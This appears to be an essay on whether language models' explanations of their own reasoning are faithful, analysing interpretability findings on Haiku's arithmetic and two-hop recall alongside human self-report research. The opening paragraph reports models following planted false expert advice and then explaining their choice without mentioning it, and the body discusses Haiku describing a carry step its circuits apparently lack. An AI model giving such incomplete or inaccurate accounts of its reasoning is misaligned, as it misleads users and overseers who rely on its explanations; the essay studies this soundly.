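In the planted-cue study, models often followed an expert's false advice and then explained their choice without mentioning the expert, which left out the cause that decided the answer. Someone who asks why a model chose an option wants to know what made the difference, so an explanation that omits it can fail them even if all its claims about the subject are correct. Leaving out the expert is a much smaller fault if the stated reasons would have produced the same answer anyway, because the advice was then only a parallel route to that answer.

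Some accounts cannot yet be judged true or false. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, the patient was a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku's suggested question was about chest pain, and part of its explanation was that chest pain would point to a more acute and possibly life-threatening heart condition. The graph has features for such a condition, and they favour asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell whether the danger had influenced the choice. That part of the explanation may be true, and nothing in the graph suggests it is false.

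### Right for the wrong reasons

None of these verdicts depends on how the model produced its account. Haiku's explanation about preeclampsia seems broadly correct, but Haiku may have been right only by luck, because it wrote what a medical text about those symptoms would say.

A researcher could test for this by suppressing the preeclampsia features while Haiku chooses its answer, writing "visual disturbances" into the conversation anyway, and then asking for the reason. If Haiku still cited preeclampsia as strongly as before, it was probably working from the text. Conversely, a model might draw on its earlier activity and misdescribe it, as the open models did when they noticed an injected concept but named the wrong one.

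A listener who wants to know what happened in this case needs the model's account to be true. But if they are deciding whether to believe the model next time, when nobody has traced a circuit, they need to know whether its accounts would change if its computation did.

### An account of Dallas and Austin

Suppose someone asked Haiku how it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it replied, "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." This answer would pass most of the tests in the table, even though it sounds at least as much like a textbook as "I carried the 1" does.

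According to the reply, there was an intermediate step, Texas, and the answer depended on it. Swapping the Texas features for California features supports this, because Haiku then answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still said Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas.

The researchers also suppressed groups of features separately. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital" itself, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They had labelled and grouped the features before running any of these tests, so they couldn't have fitted the labels to the results.

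The imagined reply would be incomplete, however. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's two-step reasoning exists alongside a "shortcut", a more direct route to Austin of the kind a model might learn by memorising similar sentences. The reply would be false only if it denied the shortcut, for example by adding "and I didn't just remember it".

The shortcut's contribution is hard to tell from the swap. It didn't keep the answer at Austin once California had replaced Texas. But the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and they sometimes had to activate them more strongly for places other than US states. Strong enough activation could override a shortcut that normally provides half the support for the answer. So the swap is good evidence that the Texas step can decide the answer, but weaker evidence of how much that step usually contributes.

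Blocking the Texas step without adding anything wouldn't fully settle this either. If each route is enough by itself, the model will still answer Austin when one is blocked, even though that route was working normally. The judge would also have to block the shortcut separately and see whether the Texas step can produce the answer alone.

### The carry account, clause by clause

Which of the four clauses in Haiku's account of 36+59 are errors depends on whether the account states a result, justifies an answer or reports a procedure.

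| Haiku's words | As a result | As a justification | As a report of a procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | Not part of the claim | True | Partly supported |
| "carried the 1" | Not part of the claim | A valid step | No counterpart found so far |
| "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | Not part of the claim | True | No counterpart found so far |
| "resulting in 95" | True | Follows from the other lines | True of the answer, but doubtful as a claim about what produced it |

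The account conflicts with the circuit only on the third reading. On that reading, the first clause is fairly accurate, although nobody has shown that Haiku represents 15 and not just a final 5. "I worked out that 6 and 9 give a 5 at the end" would be a safer claim, and if Haiku had stopped there, the account would belong in the first row of the classification, which covers harmless loss of detail.

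"Carried the 1" belongs in the row for steps with no counterpart. The third clause also seems to state the wrong dependency, because the 9 appears to come from the size estimate. Both judgments are provisional because the replacement model could have missed a carry.

Finding a carry might not show that the whole account is right. In the school method, one sum, 6+9=15, gives both the final 5 and the carried 1. Haiku might instead get the 5 from its lookup-table features and work out separately, somewhere in the size path, that 6 and 9 make more than 9. It would then be fair to say that Haiku carried a 1, but the account would be wrong to imply that the 1 and the 5 came from the same calculation. Changing the lookup-table features would alter the last digit but not the carry. I would count this as a small error in a mostly correct account, although someone who wanted to predict the effects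 of interventions might count it as a large one.

As a report of a procedure, the account is probably false, though the evidence falls well short of proof. "Carried the 1" is the clause that identifies which method Haiku used, and it has the least support. The other clauses don't make the account half true, because they fit many methods. Every correct method gets 95, and most methods that treat the last digit separately would also do something with 6 and 9.

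### People who report the school method

Many people would also say "I carried the 1" if asked how they added 36 and 59, whatever had gone on in their heads. Psychologists have been checking people's reports of mental arithmetic for decades and call some of them wrong, so calling Haiku's report wrong doesn't hold it to a higher standard.

Psychologists used to believe that children in their first two years of school always added small numbers by counting up from the larger one. For 3+6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The time this takes should grow steadily with the smaller number, and on average children's times did. In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Robert Siegler reports that he also asked the children how they had solved each problem. They described five methods, and said they had counted up from the larger number only 36% of the time. On those problems, the smaller number explained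 86% of the variation in their solution times. For each of the other methods, it explained less than 40%. The children's reports were more accurate than the theory psychologists had based on the averages.

Some reports were inaccurate. In another study, Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds addition problems over about 30 sessions. Some children said they had counted from one even though they had audibly started from the larger number.

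In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) looked for similar mistakes in children who worked silently. They gave German second graders problems of the form A+B−B, such as 18+5−5. A child can add and then subtract, or can take a shortcut by noticing that the answer is the first number. Siegler (2006) gives the details in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*. Of the 39 children tested, the study followed the 31 who didn't use the shortcut in the first of eight weekly sessions. In four of the later sessions, one group practised only on such problems, while the other also got problems like 18+5−3, where the shortcut doesn't work.

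The children explained their method after each problem. If a child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and still claimed to have added and subtracted, the researchers concluded that the child had used the shortcut unconsciously. Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported it. They averaged 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious use, and less than 3 seconds on the problem where it occurred. In the group that practised only on A+B−B problems, children used the shortcut without reporting it on 80% of the three problems just before they first reported it. The figure for all problems in the experiment was 9%.

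The time these children took dropped suddenly, so they probably hadn't just become quicker at calculating. They also had the words to describe the shortcut, since according to *Unconscious Insights*, 80% of the children reported it within five problems of first using it unconsciously. Some may have known what they were doing and given the answer they thought an adult wanted. Siegler's explanation, which he built into a computer simulation, is that children can describe a method only once the total time they have spent using it passes a threshold, so four uses of a 3-second shortcut count as much as one 12-second calculation.

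This is the closest human parallel I know of to the 36+59 exchange. The child gets the right answer and names the method taught at school, which would have worked. The researchers still treat the child's report as mistaken, because the child couldn't have followed those steps in under 3 seconds.

Later work gives reasons both to trust such reports and to doubt them. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which adults judged whether sums like 7+4=12 were correct. When they also had to do a second task, or something that interfered with silent speech, fewer reported counting and more reported remembering the answer. Silent speech is useful for counting, so this is what we would expect if the reports followed a real change of method. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* found that people's ratings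 of their strategies predicted their arithmetic performance better than anything else the study measured, though its participants were relatively good at arithmetic.

But Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) showed that instructions could push adults towards reporting either memory or calculation. In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) had 64 adults multiply single digits, sometimes with instructions to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. They asked only half of the adults to report their methods. The instructions most affected the people who were least fluent at arithmetic. Having to report can also change how quickly and accurately such people answer, so asking about the process may alter it. Haiku's case is simpler in this respect, because the researchers asked how it got 95 only after it had answered.

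Researchers also have to interpret a report before they can check it. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's descriptions into categories such as "units first, then tens" and breaking the problem into parts from left to right. The judges agreed on 97% of problems, which means that the descriptions were clear but doesn't establish that they were true.

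The wider dispute about self-reports goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position. When the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with theories about what usually causes it, rather than by observing the cause. Ericsson and Simon (1980) answered that people can accurately report information they were attending to, if someone asks at the time or soon afterwards, but not influences they never attended to. No shopper could have noticed the effect of position, which appeared only when researchers compared many shoppers.

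Someone who adds in columns and holds a 1 in mind meets Ericsson and Simon's conditions quite well. It is less clear what would count as attention in a language model. The nearest thing may be text it has already written, such as a column sum, because later passes take it as input. Haiku had written only "95", so its account looks more like the shoppers' explanations than a report from someone who has just carried a 1, unless its later passes used activity from the pass that produced "95".

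The comparison with people supports judging people and models by the same standard, but the tests differ. Siegler could detect false reports by timing people's answers. A forward pass goes through the same layers for 36+59 as for 31+52, so timing it gives almost no evidence of whether Haiku carried. For a one-word answer, researchers have to rely on errors and interventions.

### When to call an account wrong

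People who agree on all of this evidence could still disagree about whether an account is wrong, because they might apply different standards.

On a strict view, an account is wrong if any step or dependency it states fails to match the process. This takes the account literally and makes it refutable. The best objection is that hardly any account would pass, because what counts as a step depends on who is describing the process. For example, the children in Siegler and Stern's study used a method called negation. They added A and B on their fingers, then put down all the fingers for B at once and said "A". When Siegler simulated the children's behaviour on a computer, he no longer needed negation as a separate strategy. The simulation had only calculation and the shortcut, and negation appeared when the shortcut interrupted a calculation halfway through. If the simulation is right, a child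 who described negation gave a good description of what she did, even though the method she named didn't exist at the level of mechanisms.

I think the strict view can accommodate this example. The child reports that she added first and then skipped the subtraction, and she did. Her report would be false only if she had also claimed that this was a separate strategy in her mind, and children don't talk like that. The same defense doesn't work for "I carried the 1", which explicitly claims that a carry took place.

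A lenient judge would ask only whether the account helps the listener. Most people who ask Haiku about a sum want to check the answer or learn to do it themselves, and an explanation of the school method helps with both more than a description of lookup tables would. Someone who believes the account will also predict Haiku's answers correctly, as long as Haiku adds correctly.

However, so would someone who believed that Haiku counts up from 36. The methods can give different answers when something changes, which is when an explanation is most useful. Geiger and colleagues treat explanation as finding what makes a difference and being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. In the last session of the children's study, the researchers included problems like A+B+B, which look similar to A+B−B but which the shortcut gets wrong. Children who had practised only on A+B−B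 problems were more likely to apply the shortcut there too. A teacher who believed a child's claim to have calculated everything would have had no reason to expect that mistake. The lenient view is fine for judging whether a reply was helpful, but a helpful reply can still be false.

The pluralist position is harder to answer. It holds that one system can have several true descriptions that use different variables, so the carry model and the two-path model might both be true of Haiku. In discussing how to measure intelligence, Choi similarly treats a brain described by its synapses and the words it produces as a different computational system from the same brain described by its molecules and the proteins they fold.

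Geiger and colleagues give an exact example that uses the same logic as the task with two pairs of shapes. One model checks whether each pair matches and compares the results. Another checks the first pair and separately works out the final answer from all four shapes. In the second model, changing the result of the first check has no effect on the answer, because nothing uses it. Yet we can translate each model into the other without losing information by defining "the second pair matches" as "the first check agrees with the final answer".

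The same trick produces a carry. Take the version of the two-path model in which the size path supplies the tens digit, T, and let A and B be the tens digits of the two numbers. Now define a new variable:

C = T − A − B

For 36+59, C is 9−3−5=1. For 31+52, it is 8−3−5=0. Whenever the model adds correctly, C is the carry, and T equals A+B+C, as in the school method. We can also intervene on C. Setting it to 0 during 36+59 means making the tens digit equal to 3+5, which changes the answer to 85. This is my own construction, not a published result. It uses only subtraction, unlike the elaborate maps that can make a network match any algorithm.

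The best reply is that the researcher does part of the school method when intervening. To set C to 0, the researcher has to read the 3 and the 5, add them, and write the result over the tens digit. The definition would also make "I carried the 1" true of nearly everything that adds, because it fits any correct adder whose tens digit we can change separately, including one that looks up each digit in a table of stored answers.

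As Geiger and colleagues say, a system's variables depend on which operations we treat as basic. If the basic operation on a network is replacing the activity in one place with activity from another run, C has no place of its own in the two-path model, and a language model that added this way would be wrong to say that it carried. A pluralist can choose other operations, but has to name them and show that they would make the account false of at least some adders that don't carry.
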